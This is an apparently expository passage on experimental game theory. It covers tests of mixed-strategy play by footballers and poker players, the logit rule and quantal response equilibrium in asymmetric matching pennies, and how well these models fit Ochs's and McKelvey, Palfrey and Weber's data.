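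Levitt and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier finding that professional footballers choose independently from round to round. They tested students, bridge players, poker players and 32 footballers from three American professional teams. The poker players were a strong test because poker rewards random bluffing and many of them made a living from it. They reported average poker earnings of $120,111 a year. In the constant-sum game with two actions, the equilibrium was to play a red card 67 per cent of the time. The poker players did so 56 per cent of the time and the students 61 per cent. About a fifth of the students and poker players failed the independence test in this game, and repeating a choice too often was at least as common as switching too often.

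The American footballers, who played only O'Neill's game, came reasonably close to choosing independently from round to round but missed the predicted frequencies. Among those in the row role, 63 per cent played at least one card more than ten percentage points above or below its predicted frequency. When the researchers asked twelve of the footballers whether the game reminded them of any other, none mentioned penalties. They asked twenty directly whether it resembled penalties, and five clearly said yes. Many professional footballers rarely take a penalty, and 44 per cent of the sample said they always kick the same way when they do.

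The Spanish professionals played 200 rounds in one role in a university laboratory, with screens to hide their cards, while the Americans played 75 rounds in each of two roles in their own locker rooms, against teammates and without screens. Levitt and colleagues say they do not know which of these differences matters, but they favour the explanation that skill at randomising does not transfer outside the setting where people learned it. In support, they cite a separate study of online poker, which found that players who mix earn about the same from each action they mix.

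John Wooders objected, more basically, that the Spanish professionals had not played equilibrium. His reanalysis, *Does Experience Teach?* (2010), found that professionals who overplayed a card in the first half of the experiment tended to underplay it in the second. Independent draws from a fixed mixture would not produce this pattern. He also found that the spread of frequencies across professionals was far from what equilibrium implies, and that the students came closer to the theory on these measures.

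According to Levitt and colleagues, none of the footballers in the penalty-based game missed the equilibrium frequency by more than five percentage points. By a rough calculation, a player who independently chose one action with probability 0.36 in each of 200 rounds would miss by more than that about one time in seven. Players who land this close to the target so consistently are probably keeping track of how often they have used each action. An opponent who knew this could predict that they would soon return to an action they had neglected.

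### What noise can explain

Explaining Ochs's results requires a model in which players favour the better action but do not always choose it. If players also choose independently of earlier rounds, such a model easily explains some of the failures above.

A stochastic choice model allows choice frequencies to differ from the Nash equilibrium and one action to pay more than another. Nash equilibrium rules out such unequal payoffs, but ten of O'Neill's subjects had them. A noisy player who uses the better action 60 per cent of the time behaves as the model predicts. The model can also account for differences between people if some are more sensitive to payoffs than others, but this does not explain why someone persistently favours the worse action.

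If players' expectations of their opponents don't change, the model cannot explain why they switch too often, because the payoffs are the same in every round and it therefore gives them the same probabilities each time. It cannot represent a player who is less likely to choose heads because their last two choices were heads. Adding more noise to the player's choices does not help, since that noise would also be independent from round to round.

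Sticking with one action for too long is easier to explain, because expectations can change. A row player who comes to think that Left has become more common will choose Up more often for a while, and learning models build on this idea. If a whole group's expectations shift together, its average choices may rotate around the equilibrium. But changing expectations can hardly explain the subject who switched twice in a hundred rounds against a computer whose probabilities never changed.

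Dependence between rounds also distorts the statistics that researchers use to compare models. If a player switches 58 per cent of the time, the rate estimated in the slides, their averages vary about 15 per cent less than they would if the choices were independent, whereas the averages of a player who tends to repeat choices vary more. Most comparisons count every choice as a separate piece of evidence, so they exaggerate how decisively one model beats another when subjects tend to repeat their choices.

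A model that wrongly assumes that choices are independent from round to round may still describe how often people choose each action. A player's expected payoffs depend on how often the opponent chooses each action, and the order matters only if the player can predict it. Few players in O'Neill's experiment could.

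## How do noisy choices produce an own-payoff effect?

Ochs's row players chose Up more often when X was larger, and Ochs suspected that errors in decision-making caused this. But errors produce the effect only when each player also responds to the other's errors.

### Adding errors to Nash play

The simplest way to allow for errors is to keep Nash equilibrium and assume that people sometimes miss it. In the noisy Nash model, each player follows the equilibrium mixture with probability γ and otherwise picks an action at random. The choice frequencies are then:

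p = γ × 1/2 + (1 − γ) × 1/2 = 1/2

q = γ × 1/(X + 1) + (1 − γ) × 1/2

γ drops out of the first equation, so p stays at 0.5 for every X. This is why the half-random population could account for the column players in Ochs's X = 4 game but not the row players.

The problem with this model is that players don't react to each other's errors. Suppose X = 9 and γ = 0.5. Column players choose Left 30 per cent of the time, which makes Up worth 2.7 to a row player and Down only 0.7. The careful row players still mix equally, as if column players chose Left 10 per cent of the time and the two actions paid the same. The model follows what Goeree and colleagues (2002) describe as the standard method, which is to calculate the Nash equilibrium and then add noise to the equilibrium decisions.

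In the noisy Nash model, a player is also as likely to make an error that greatly reduces their payoff as one that barely reduces it. Psychologists had known for decades that people do not make errors this way.

### From lights and sounds to economic choice

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the modelling of imperfect choice to work by the mathematical psychologists L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959. In the experiments behind this work, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They seldom made a mistake when the difference was large, but their answers became closer to random as it shrank.

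Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total intensity. If payoffs replace brightness, a person choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1 picks the better option two times in three. The rule breaks down with negative payoffs. Its predictions also change when a constant is added to all of a player's payoffs, which does not change a game's equilibria. For example, adding 5 to both payoffs makes them 7 and 6 and lowers the probability of the better choice from 0.67 to 0.54, although the better option is still worth 1 more.

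Replacing each payoff with an exponential function of it solves both problems. The result is the logit rule. For a player whose actions have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂:

Probability of action 1 = exp(λπ₁) / [exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂))]

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the payoffs, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to that difference. When λ = 0, both actions have probability one half. When λ = 1, a player picks the better action 73 per cent of the time if it pays 1 more, 88 per cent if it pays 2 more and 98 per cent if it pays 4 more. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better action goes to one, however small its advantage.

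Luce also showed that the logit rule follows from two axioms. Adding a constant to all payoffs must not change the choice probabilities, and the relative probability of any two options must not depend on the payoff of a third.

Economists reached the same formula by modeling factors that an observer does not see. In a Nobel lecture, the economist McFadden (2000) recalled that traditional consumer theory attributed departures from its predictions to errors in the data, not to unobserved factors in the people themselves. Drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, McFadden instead assumed that a population has a distribution of tastes. As McFadden explained in Access Magazine, a change in the cost of one alternative then shifts the point in the distribution at which people switch to another, so the probability of each choice varies predictably with costs. An early application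 was the choice of a route to work.

### Deriving the logit rule

Economists call this approach random utility. A row player's perceived payoff from each action is its expected payoff plus a random term, and the player chooses whichever action looks better. Write Δ for the expected payoff of Up minus that of Down, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the random terms attached to Up and Down. Dividing the terms by λ makes them less important as λ grows. The player chooses Up if Δ + ε₁/λ > ε₂/λ, which is the same as

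ε₂ < ε₁ + λΔ.

The probability of this depends on the distribution of the random terms. Suppose each random term ε is drawn independently from the double-exponential distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, so the probability that ε is below z is exp(−e⁻ᶻ). The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Hold ε₁ fixed at some value x. The probability that ε₂ falls below x + λΔ is exp(−e⁻ˣ × e^(−λΔ)).
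2. Average this over all values of x, weighting each by its density, e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ). The two exponentials combine into one, and the average is the integral of e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ[1 + e^(−λΔ)]) over x.
3. Substitute t = e⁻ˣ. The integral becomes that of exp(−t[1 + e^(−λΔ)]) for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/[1 + e^(−λΔ)].

The last expression is the logit rule, which also applies outside games. Voteview's *Derivation of the Logit Probability* sets up the same comparison for a legislator choosing between Yea and Nay.

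The double-exponential distribution is used for convenience, and normally distributed terms produce a similar S-shaped curve called probit. The important assumption is that the terms are independent and come from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the larger, so a player facing equal payoffs chooses each action half the time, and when payoffs differ, the better action always has a probability above one half. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without this assumption, the models described below can match any choice frequencies in a single game.

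### Harsanyi's disturbed payoffs

Noisy choice entered game theory through an attempt to defend Nash equilibrium. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, players are indifferent between actions yet choose each with exactly the right probability. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, wanted a better justification for mixed strategies. He added to each player's payoffs a small random term that only that player observes. Each player then nearly always has one best action and takes it, but opponents cannot see the term, so the choice looks random to them.

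Suppose that in asymmetric matching pennies with X = 9, each row player has a private bonus or penalty for choosing Up, equally likely to be any amount between −0.1 and 0.1, and each column player has a similar one for choosing Left. In equilibrium, a row player chooses Up whenever the bonus is above about −0.008, which happens 54 per cent of the time, and column players choose Left 10.1 per cent of the time. These frequencies are close to the Nash values of 50 and 10 per cent, even though no player randomises. If the bonuses shrink towards zero, the frequencies approach those values. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost all mixed equilibria are limits of this kind.

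Harsanyi studied what happens as the disturbances vanish. If they stay large, choices in the same example are far from Nash equilibrium. With bonuses between −0.5 and 0.5, row players choose Up 69 per cent of the time and column players choose Left 12 per cent of the time. With the same bonuses, row players choose Up 64 per cent of the time when X = 4 and 50 per cent when X = 1. Row players therefore choose Up more often as their own prize grows, which is the effect Ochs observed.

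Because the bonuses are spread evenly over their range, each choice probability in this example is a linear function of the payoff difference. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, credit Robert Rosenthal with an early model of games (1989) that used such linear responses. They note that models of this sort came late to experimental game theory. Earlier work treated errors either as vanishingly small trembles, used to choose among equilibria, or as random slips unrelated to payoffs.

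### Quantal response equilibrium

The general model came from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. "Quantal" refers to a choice among separate options, such as Up and Down, as opposed to a choice of quantity. In a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, each player responds stochastically to the other player's actual choice probabilities, errors included. With the logit rule, the game in the first table of this subject has a QRE at any pair (p, q) that satisfies both of these equations:

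p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[(X + 1)q − 1]))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[1 − 2p]))

The first square bracket is how much more Up pays than Down, and the second is how much more Left pays than Right. In games with more actions, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff).

The two equations define a fixed point, a pair of probabilities (p, q). If both players expect these probabilities and respond with the logit rule, they play with those same probabilities.

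An example from the 2018 paper by Goeree and colleagues makes the idea easier to see because it has only one unknown. Two people each choose between two locations. Location 1 pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other person also goes there, and Location 2 always pays 0.5. Each person follows Luce's ratio rule, so p must equal (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). When V = 5/3, p is 2/3, because Location 1 then pays 1, which is two thirds of the total of 1.5. If people expected a lower p, they would go to Location 1 more often than they expected others to, and their expectation would be wrong.

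Players in a QRE therefore make errors when they choose, but they know how often their opponent chooses each action. They don't predict the opponent's action in a particular round. Assuming such accurate beliefs is a strong assumption about people in their first few rounds, and more reasonable for people who have played many rounds against changing opponents.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has a QRE. Their proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which any continuous rule that maps a region such as a square (including its edges) into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The theorem applies here because the possible values of (p, q) form a square and a small change in one player's probabilities causes only a small change in the other's response. It does not apply directly to best responses, because they jump from one action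 to the other.

Matching pennies has only one quantal response equilibrium for each λ, although some games have several. When row players choose Up more often (a higher p), column players choose Left less often (a lower q), which in turn makes row players choose Up less often. Row players' response to p therefore falls as p rises, so it can equal p at only one value.

### How one player's errors change the other's incentives

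Suppose that X = 9 and λ = 1, and that both players begin by expecting the Nash frequencies, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. Each player is then indifferent between their two actions, and an indifferent logit player chooses each action half the time, whatever the value of λ. This matches the Nash equilibrium for row players, but column players choose Left 50 per cent of the time instead of 10. They would choose Right nine times as often as Left only if Right had a higher expected payoff, so the Nash frequencies cannot be a QRE when X = 9.

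Row players now have a strong incentive to choose Up. With Left at 50 per cent, Up is worth 4.5 and Down 0.5, and a logit player with that advantage chooses Up 98 per cent of the time. Right is then worth 0.98 to column players and Left only 0.02, so they cut Left to 28 per cent. This reduces the value of Up to 2.48, against 0.72 for Down, and row players cut Up to 85 per cent. Column players respond by raising Left to 33 per cent, and row players raise Up to 91 per cent. The swings get smaller until play settles with Up at p = 0.89 and Left at q = 0.31.

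Repeating the calculation for each of Ochs's three games gives the following equilibria, all with λ = 1:

| X | p (Up) | q (Left) | Up pays | Down pays | Right pays | Left pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The row players choose Up more often as their own prize rises. The column players' frequency of Left falls from 0.50 to 0.39 and 0.31, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts 0.2 and 0.1. These two departures from equilibrium support each other. Column players choose Left too often because they lose at most 1 by doing so, and this keeps Up profitable for row players. Row players therefore choose Up too often, which gives column players a reason to choose Right.

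Each group's errors also raise the other group's average payoff. At X = 9, row players average about 2.6 points per play and column players about 0.65, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium.

When X = 1, the noise has no effect on the averages. If both players choose evenly, neither has an incentive to change, so the QRE is (0.5, 0.5) for every λ. We therefore cannot use the symmetric game to distinguish QRE from Nash equilibrium.

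### Crossing response curves

A graph can show the same argument, with q, the probability of Left, on the horizontal axis and p, the probability of Up, on the vertical axis. For X = 9, a row player who always best responds chooses Down when q is below 0.1 and Up when q is above it. This response is a step that runs along the bottom of the graph, rises vertically at q = 0.1, and then runs along the top. A column player who always best responds chooses Left when p is below 0.5 and Right when p is above it, which gives a step that crosses the graph horizontally at p = 0.5. The two steps cross once, at the Nash equilibrium.

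With λ = 1, both steps become smooth curves. The row player's curve still passes through p = 0.5 at q = 0.1, the point of indifference, but rises gradually, to 0.89 at q = 0.31 and 0.98 at q = 0.5. The column player's curve falls from q = 0.73 when Up never happens, through q = 0.5 when Up happens half the time, to q = 0.27 when Up is certain. The curves cross above and to the right of the Nash equilibrium.

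An increase in X raises the row player's curve, because Up is worth more for any given frequency of Left. The column player's payoffs have not changed, so their curve does not move, and the crossing point shifts along it towards more Up and less Left. Any smooth rule under which better actions become more likely gives an own-payoff effect in this game. The argument therefore does not depend on the logit formula or on the value of λ, provided that players respond to payoffs at all.

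The picture also limits where the crossing point can be. If p were 0.5 or less, Left would pay at least as well as Right, so column players would choose Left at least half the time. With X above 1, row players would then prefer Up, which contradicts p being 0.5 or less. So p is above 0.5, which means Right pays more and q is below 0.5. And q must be above the Nash value of 1/(X + 1), since otherwise row players would have no reason to favour Up. For X = 4, the possible crossing points fill the rectangle with p between 0.5 and 1 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. The averages in Ochs's X = 4 game, 0.56 and 0.35, fall inside it.

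Reaching every point of that rectangle would require separate λs for row and column players. Goeree and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that there is little reason to expect the two groups to differ, because experimenters assign the roles at random. With a common λ, the possible equilibria for each X form a single curve.

### What happens as players become more accurate

That curve starts in the centre of the square, where λ = 0 and everyone chooses at random. For X = 9 it takes the following path:

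| λ | p (Up) | q (Left) | Up's advantage over Down | Right's advantage over Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 3.18 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Infinity (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Row players respond first. Against random opponents, Up pays 4 more than Down, so even slight sensitivity to payoffs raises p. Column players initially have no reason to favor Left or Right, which pay the same when Up and Down are equally common. They begin to favor one only once Up becomes more common than Down, and they shift slowly because their payoffs never differ by more than 1.

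The frequency of Up peaks just below 0.90, when λ is a little above 1. Beyond that point, column players respond accurately enough that the frequency of Left falls quickly, and Up's payoff advantage shrinks faster than row players' sensitivity to it grows. At λ = 5 the frequency of Up has fallen to 0.70, although q is already close to its Nash value. Row players' departure from equilibrium therefore persists to much higher λ than column players' departure.

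The own-payoff effect persists because column players still need an incentive to favor Right. To choose Right nine times as often as Left, a logit player must expect Right to pay more by ln 9/λ, or about 2.2/λ. At λ = 10 this advantage is about 0.22, which requires p to be about 0.61. As λ grows, a smaller advantage is enough, and p returns to one half. The effect is strongest at intermediate levels of noise and disappears both for players who choose at random and for players who never err.

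McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in general, if λ increases without limit and the logit equilibria approach some set of probabilities, those probabilities are a Nash equilibrium. However, some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of logit equilibria. In almost all games, the path that starts from random choice leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, so the model can also be used to select one equilibrium when a game has several. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, so the path must end there.

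For X = 4, the path is similar but flatter, with p peaking at about 0.73. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show that it passes exactly through p = 5/7 and q = 2/7, which can be checked by hand. At these frequencies, Up pays 3/7 more than Down, and Right pays 3/7 more than Left. A logit player chooses the better action with probability 5/7, or 2.5 times as often as the other, when λ × 3/7 = ln 2.5, so λ is about 2.14 for both players.

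Most other points require a computer. Letting the players respond to each other in turn, as in the example with λ = 1, can fail to settle. When X = 9 and λ = 2, the players respond so sharply that each swing is larger than the last. Turocy strongly warns against this shortcut. The reliable method is to start at λ = 0, where the answer is known, and follow the curve in small steps.

### Why the size of payoffs matters

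The parameter λ measures sensitivity per unit of payoff, such as a point, a cent or a dollar, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. With a fixed λ, QRE predicts that people choose more accurately when more is at stake, whereas the scale of payoffs has no effect on Nash equilibrium. Experiments that vary the scale could therefore test between the two theories.

The predicted own-payoff effect also depends partly on what the researcher assumes a point is worth to each player, which complicates comparisons between published results. McKelvey and Palfrey converted Ochs's points into cents at rates that leave the Nash equilibrium of the X = 4 game at (0.5, 0.2) but make row players a quarter as sensitive to a point as column players. Turocy calculates that with λ = 1.5 and payoffs measured in cents, the model's equilibrium is p = 0.61 and q = 0.41. The highest p the model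 can produce in these units is about 0.62, compared with 0.73 when both players' points count equally.

### Mistakes or hidden preferences

The random terms in the derivation of the logit rule have two different interpretations. One is that they are mistakes, in which a player misjudges expected payoffs, perhaps because working them out takes effort, and may choose the worse action, as a subject asked to pick the brighter of two lights might pick the dimmer. Haile and colleagues add that a researcher need not take the terms literally to accept that people usually come close to the best action without always choosing it.

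The other interpretation is that the terms are real parts of the player's preferences that the researcher cannot observe. A player may feel envy or generosity towards the opponent, dislike risk or be fond of one action. Such a player makes no mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, showed that a QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoffs contain private disturbances, as in Harsanyi's model. The equivalence requires that players know how the disturbances are distributed and that the disturbances are independent across players.

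Both interpretations lead to the same equations, so we cannot distinguish them using the group frequencies of Up and Left. But lasting tastes would make some players favour the same action for many rounds, whereas fresh mistakes would vary from one decision to the next. Practice should also reduce mistakes and raise λ, but there is no obvious reason for it to change people's tastes. The interpretation matters for welfare too, because a row player who chooses Down when Up pays more has lost money if the choice was a mistake, but got what they wanted if it reflected their tastes.

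Neither interpretation fits Ochs's procedure perfectly. His subjects divided ten plays between two actions, and many mixed. A player with a single perceived payoff for each action would put all ten plays on the better one. To explain a division of six and four, the model needs a separate random term for each play or a different source of noise. Bland and Turocy mention one possible source, a taste for randomising itself. The logit rule also follows if people get satisfaction from randomising in proportion to the entropy of their mixture, a standard measure of unpredictability. A player with that taste would choose to mix, and would shift the mixture towards Up as the prize for Up grew.

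## How well does quantal response equilibrium fit the data?

For each value of λ, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts one pair of choice frequencies in a matching pennies game. Researchers can't observe λ directly, so they choose the value that brings the prediction closest to the observed choices and then check how close it is. In McKelvey and Palfrey's first fits, QRE matched Ochs's data far better than Nash equilibrium did. QRE did much worse in a larger experiment that they ran with Roberto Weber five years later.

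### Estimating λ

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose that the row players chose Up N_U times and Down N_D times, and that the column players chose Left N_L times and Right N_R times. For any λ, the researcher works out the equilibrium frequencies p(λ) and q(λ) and then calculates the log-likelihood:

log L(λ) = N_U ln p(λ) + N_D ln(1 − p(λ)) + N_L ln q(λ) + N_R ln(1 − q(λ))

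The log-likelihood is always negative, and a number closer to zero means a better fit. If one model's log-likelihood is higher than another's by 1, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the first model.

In the first sixteen rounds of Ochs's X = 4 game, each role made 1,280 plays. About 675 of the row players' plays were Up and about 468 of the column players' were Left. With payoffs in cents, as McKelvey and Palfrey converted them, four values of λ give these results:

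| λ | p (Up) | q (Left) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1,774.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.608 | 0.411 | −1,748.7 |
| 1.85 | 0.616 | 0.383 | −1,747.6 |
| Infinity (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.200 | −1,822.3 |

The best value is 1.85, and its log-likelihood matches the −1,747 that McKelvey and Palfrey published. But 1.5 fits almost as well. At the 5 per cent level, a standard test rejects only values whose log-likelihood is more than about 1.9 below the maximum.

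Turocy tested how precisely λ can be estimated by simulating players whose true λ was 1.5. In 100 simulated experiments with 50 plays in each role, the estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. With 1,280 independent plays, the standard deviation would be about 0.15. If each of Ochs's ten-play decisions counts as only one observation, it would be about 0.5.

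The curve of equilibria also bends back on itself in asymmetric matching pennies. Bland and Turocy point out that the likelihood can therefore have two peaks, one nearer random play and one nearer Nash equilibrium. A small change in the data can move the best estimate from one peak to the other.

Some researchers estimate λ without computing the equilibrium. They treat the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, calculate what each action would have earned against those frequencies, and choose the λ that best explains the choices given those fixed payoffs. This is fast even in games with thousands of actions, and the estimate approaches the true λ as the data grow if the players are in a QRE. In Turocy's simulations, however, it gave a lower λ than the full method 86 per cent of the time, and its estimates averaged 1.35.

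### The 1995 fit to Ochs's data

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ separately for each block of rounds:

| Rounds | Estimated λ | Observed p | Fitted p | Observed q | Fitted q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.85 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 |
| 49–52 | Infinity | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 |

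The fit is almost exact in the third block and reasonable in the second. In the first block, the model predicts the column players' choices roughly correctly but greatly overpredicts how often the row players chose Up.

The estimates of λ do not establish that players became more accurate with experience until they reached Nash equilibrium. They are too uncertain to show a difference between the first two blocks, and the last estimate is an artefact of the model's limits. Every QRE of this game has p of at least one half, but p in the last block was 0.455, so the likelihood is highest at the end of the curve, which is the Nash equilibrium. The method that uses observed payoffs gives λ = 0, or random play, for the same four rounds. Bland and Turocy calculate that the two players' combined expected payoff in that block was lower than if both had tossed coins.

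To judge how well QRE fits, we compare it with other models using the log-likelihoods below, calculated from the published frequencies. QRE and noisy Nash each have one parameter to estimate in each block. In noisy Nash, this is γ, the probability of equilibrium play.

| Rounds | QRE | Noisy Nash | Nash | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | −1,748 | −1,728 | −1,822 | −1,774 |
| 17–32 | −1,735 | −1,745 | −1,870 | −1,774 |
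| 33–48 | −1,640 | −1,671 | −1,709 | −1,774 |
| 49–52 | −420 | −413 | −420 | −444 |
| All | −5,543 | −5,557 | −5,821 | −5,767 |

Nash equilibrium does worse overall than assuming that everyone tosses a coin, because it predicts Left far too rarely. QRE beats Nash equilibrium by 278, and the margin is still decisive after dividing by ten to allow for players choosing ten plays at a time. The same adjustment reduces QRE's lead over noisy Nash from 14 to 1.4, which is little evidence either way. Noisy Nash fits better in the first block, when the row players had hardly begun to favour Up, and QRE fits better in the next two, after they had begun to do so.

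The result also depends on McKelvey and Palfrey's conversion of points into cents, which lowers the p that the model predicts. If a point mattered equally to both players, the best QRE fit to the first block would have a log-likelihood of about −1,772, barely better than random play.

Goeree and colleagues (2002) fitted one error parameter to all three of Ochs's games and found that the model overpredicts the own-payoff effect. Their estimate of μ = 0.66 corresponds to a λ of about 1.5 per point. At X = 4, the fitted model predicts that row players choose Up 73 per cent of the time, but they did so 56 per cent of the time.

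### Multiplying the payoffs by four

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested QRE's prediction that, for a fixed λ, people choose more accurately when payoffs are larger.

The experiment used four games: Ochs's X = 9 game, the same game with only the column player's payoffs multiplied by four, the same game with both players' payoffs multiplied by four, and Ochs's X = 4 game. There were eight sessions of 12 subjects, and each session played two of the games for 50 rounds each, for a total of 4,800 plays in each role.

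The table shows the observed frequencies and the closest QRE, with λ estimated separately for each game. Here and below, λ is measured per point, where one point is the column player's prize in the first game.

| Game | Observed p | Observed q | Best λ | Fitted p | Fitted q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 9 | 0.643 | 0.241 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| X = 9, column's payoffs × 4 | 0.630 | 0.244 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
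| X = 9, all payoffs × 4 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| X = 4 | 0.550 | 0.328 | 7.5 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

If λ were a fixed trait of the players, the first game's estimate of 5.4 would also predict play in the second and third games, which had larger payoffs. The frequency of Up should then fall from 0.69 to about 0.55 in both. The observed frequency fell by only 0.013 in the second game and 0.049 in the third, and Left became slightly more common when it should have become rarer. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber concluded that their data gave little support to the predictions about payoff size. The best-fitting λ also differs tenfold between the second and fourth games.

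Risk aversion could also explain the missing effect, because a prize four times as large may not be worth four times as much to the winner.

The model also has trouble fitting both players' choices within a single game. At X = 9, a λ of about 1.5 gives the observed frequency of Left, 0.24, but predicts 0.89 for Up, where the observed frequency is 0.64. A λ of about 7 gives roughly the right frequency of Up but predicts 0.11 for Left. The observed point lies inside the bend of the curve, and the best estimate of λ is a compromise between the two sides.

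The log-likelihoods below follow from the rounded frequencies, so each may be out by a unit or two.

| Game | Plays per role | QRE | Noisy Nash | Nash | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 9 | 1,800 | −2,287 | −2,242 | −2,390 | −2,495 |
| X = 9, column's payoffs × 4 | 1,200 | −1,478 | −1,499 | −1,602 | −1,664 |
| X = 9, all payoffs × 4 | 1,200 | −1,605 | −1,516 | −1,636 | −1,664 |
| X = 4 | 600 | −817 | −796 | −823 | −832 |

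QRE fits better than Nash equilibrium and random play in every game, but noisy Nash fits better than QRE in three of the four. QRE fits best only in the game where the column players' payoffs are larger, because raising the column players' sensitivity lowers the predicted frequency of Left without requiring the row players to be more accurate.

Noisy Nash fits better even though it predicts p = 0.5 in all four games, while the row players chose Up more than half the time in every game and more often at X = 9 than at X = 4. It can match the column players exactly, and its error on the row players worsens its overall fit only modestly. QRE predicts the right kind of departure from Nash equilibrium in both roles, but when it fits the column players, it overstates the departure for the row players. The experiment therefore supports the direction of QRE's own-payoff effect but suggests that the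 effect is smaller than QRE predicts.

### Letting λ differ between people

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's remedy was to give each person their own λ. Some people may calculate more carefully than others or care more about the money, so the average may not match any one person's behaviour.

When players have different λs, the model must also specify what they believe about each other's λs. According to Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, the 2000 version assumed self-centred beliefs, in which each player thinks everyone else has the same λ as they do. A player with a λ of 5 then plays exactly as in an ordinary QRE with a λ of 5, and the group average is an average of points along the QRE curve.

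Quantal response equilibrium can fit better if λ differs between subjects, because the average of several points on its curve of predictions can lie inside the bend of the curve, where the data are. If a third of the subjects in the X = 9 game have a λ of 0 and the rest have a λ of 5, the first group chooses both Up and Left half the time, and the second chooses Up 70 per cent of the time and Left 12 per cent. Together they choose Up 63 per cent of the time and Left 24 per cent, compared with the observed 64 and 24 per cent. The log-likelihood for that game rises from −2,287 to about −2,167, which is nearly the highest that any model of the group frequencies could achieve. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also found that allowing different λs fitted significantly better than using one.

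Some of this improvement comes from flexibility, because the example fits two frequencies with two free parameters, the share of random players and the λ of the others. Predicting play at larger payoffs is a harder test. Multiplying all payoffs by four leaves the share of random players at one third and has the same effect as raising the others' λ from 5 to 20, so Up should fall to about 0.54. The observed frequency was 0.594. When only the column players' payoffs are larger, the prediction is again about 0.54, but the observed frequency was 0.630. Differences between people can therefore explain why the frequencies in a single game lie off the curve, but not why larger payoffs changed play so little.

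The fit in the example depends heavily on the self-centred beliefs. In the X = 9 game, Up earned on average 1.41 points more than Down, and Right earned 0.29 more than Left. The row players therefore had about five times as much to gain from choosing the better action, yet they chose it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the column players. A logit player who knows how the other group chooses makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, whatever their λ. If everyone has correct beliefs and the two roles have the same mix of λs, as random assignment should roughly ensure, the row players should have chosen the better action more often than the column players. The self-centred model avoids this prediction because its careful row players wrongly believe that column players choose Left as rarely as they would in that role, and so see little advantage in Up.

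Later models varied what players believe about each other's λ. Rogers and colleagues define a general framework in which players know how someone with any given λ would behave but may disagree about how common each λ is. In the special case they call heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of λ. This model reduces to ordinary QRE when all players have the same λ.

In another special case, truncated QRE, players underestimate their opponents. Each player believes that no opponent's λ exceeds some limit, which rises with the player's own λ, but correctly judges the relative frequencies of λs below it. Rogers and colleagues give three reasons to expect such beliefs. People who could work out what more skilled players do would usually copy them, psychologists have found that people are often overconfident about their relative skill, and thinking through more types of opponent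 takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

Truncated QRE also connects noisy choice to the cognitive hierarchy model, which seems quite different. In that model, some players choose at random, others respond perfectly to those random players, others respond perfectly to a mixture of the first two groups, and so on. The players who don't choose at random choose without error, but they are wrong about whom they are playing. Rogers and colleagues prove that this model is a limiting case of truncated QRE in which every type except the random one becomes perfectly sensitive to payoffs.

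In their own experiments, the models fitted about equally well in most games. They found significant evidence that people differ in sensitivity, and evidence that players underestimate others in some games. These results support giving people different λs, but they do not establish that self-centred beliefs are the right assumption for matching pennies.

### Can one λ serve several games?

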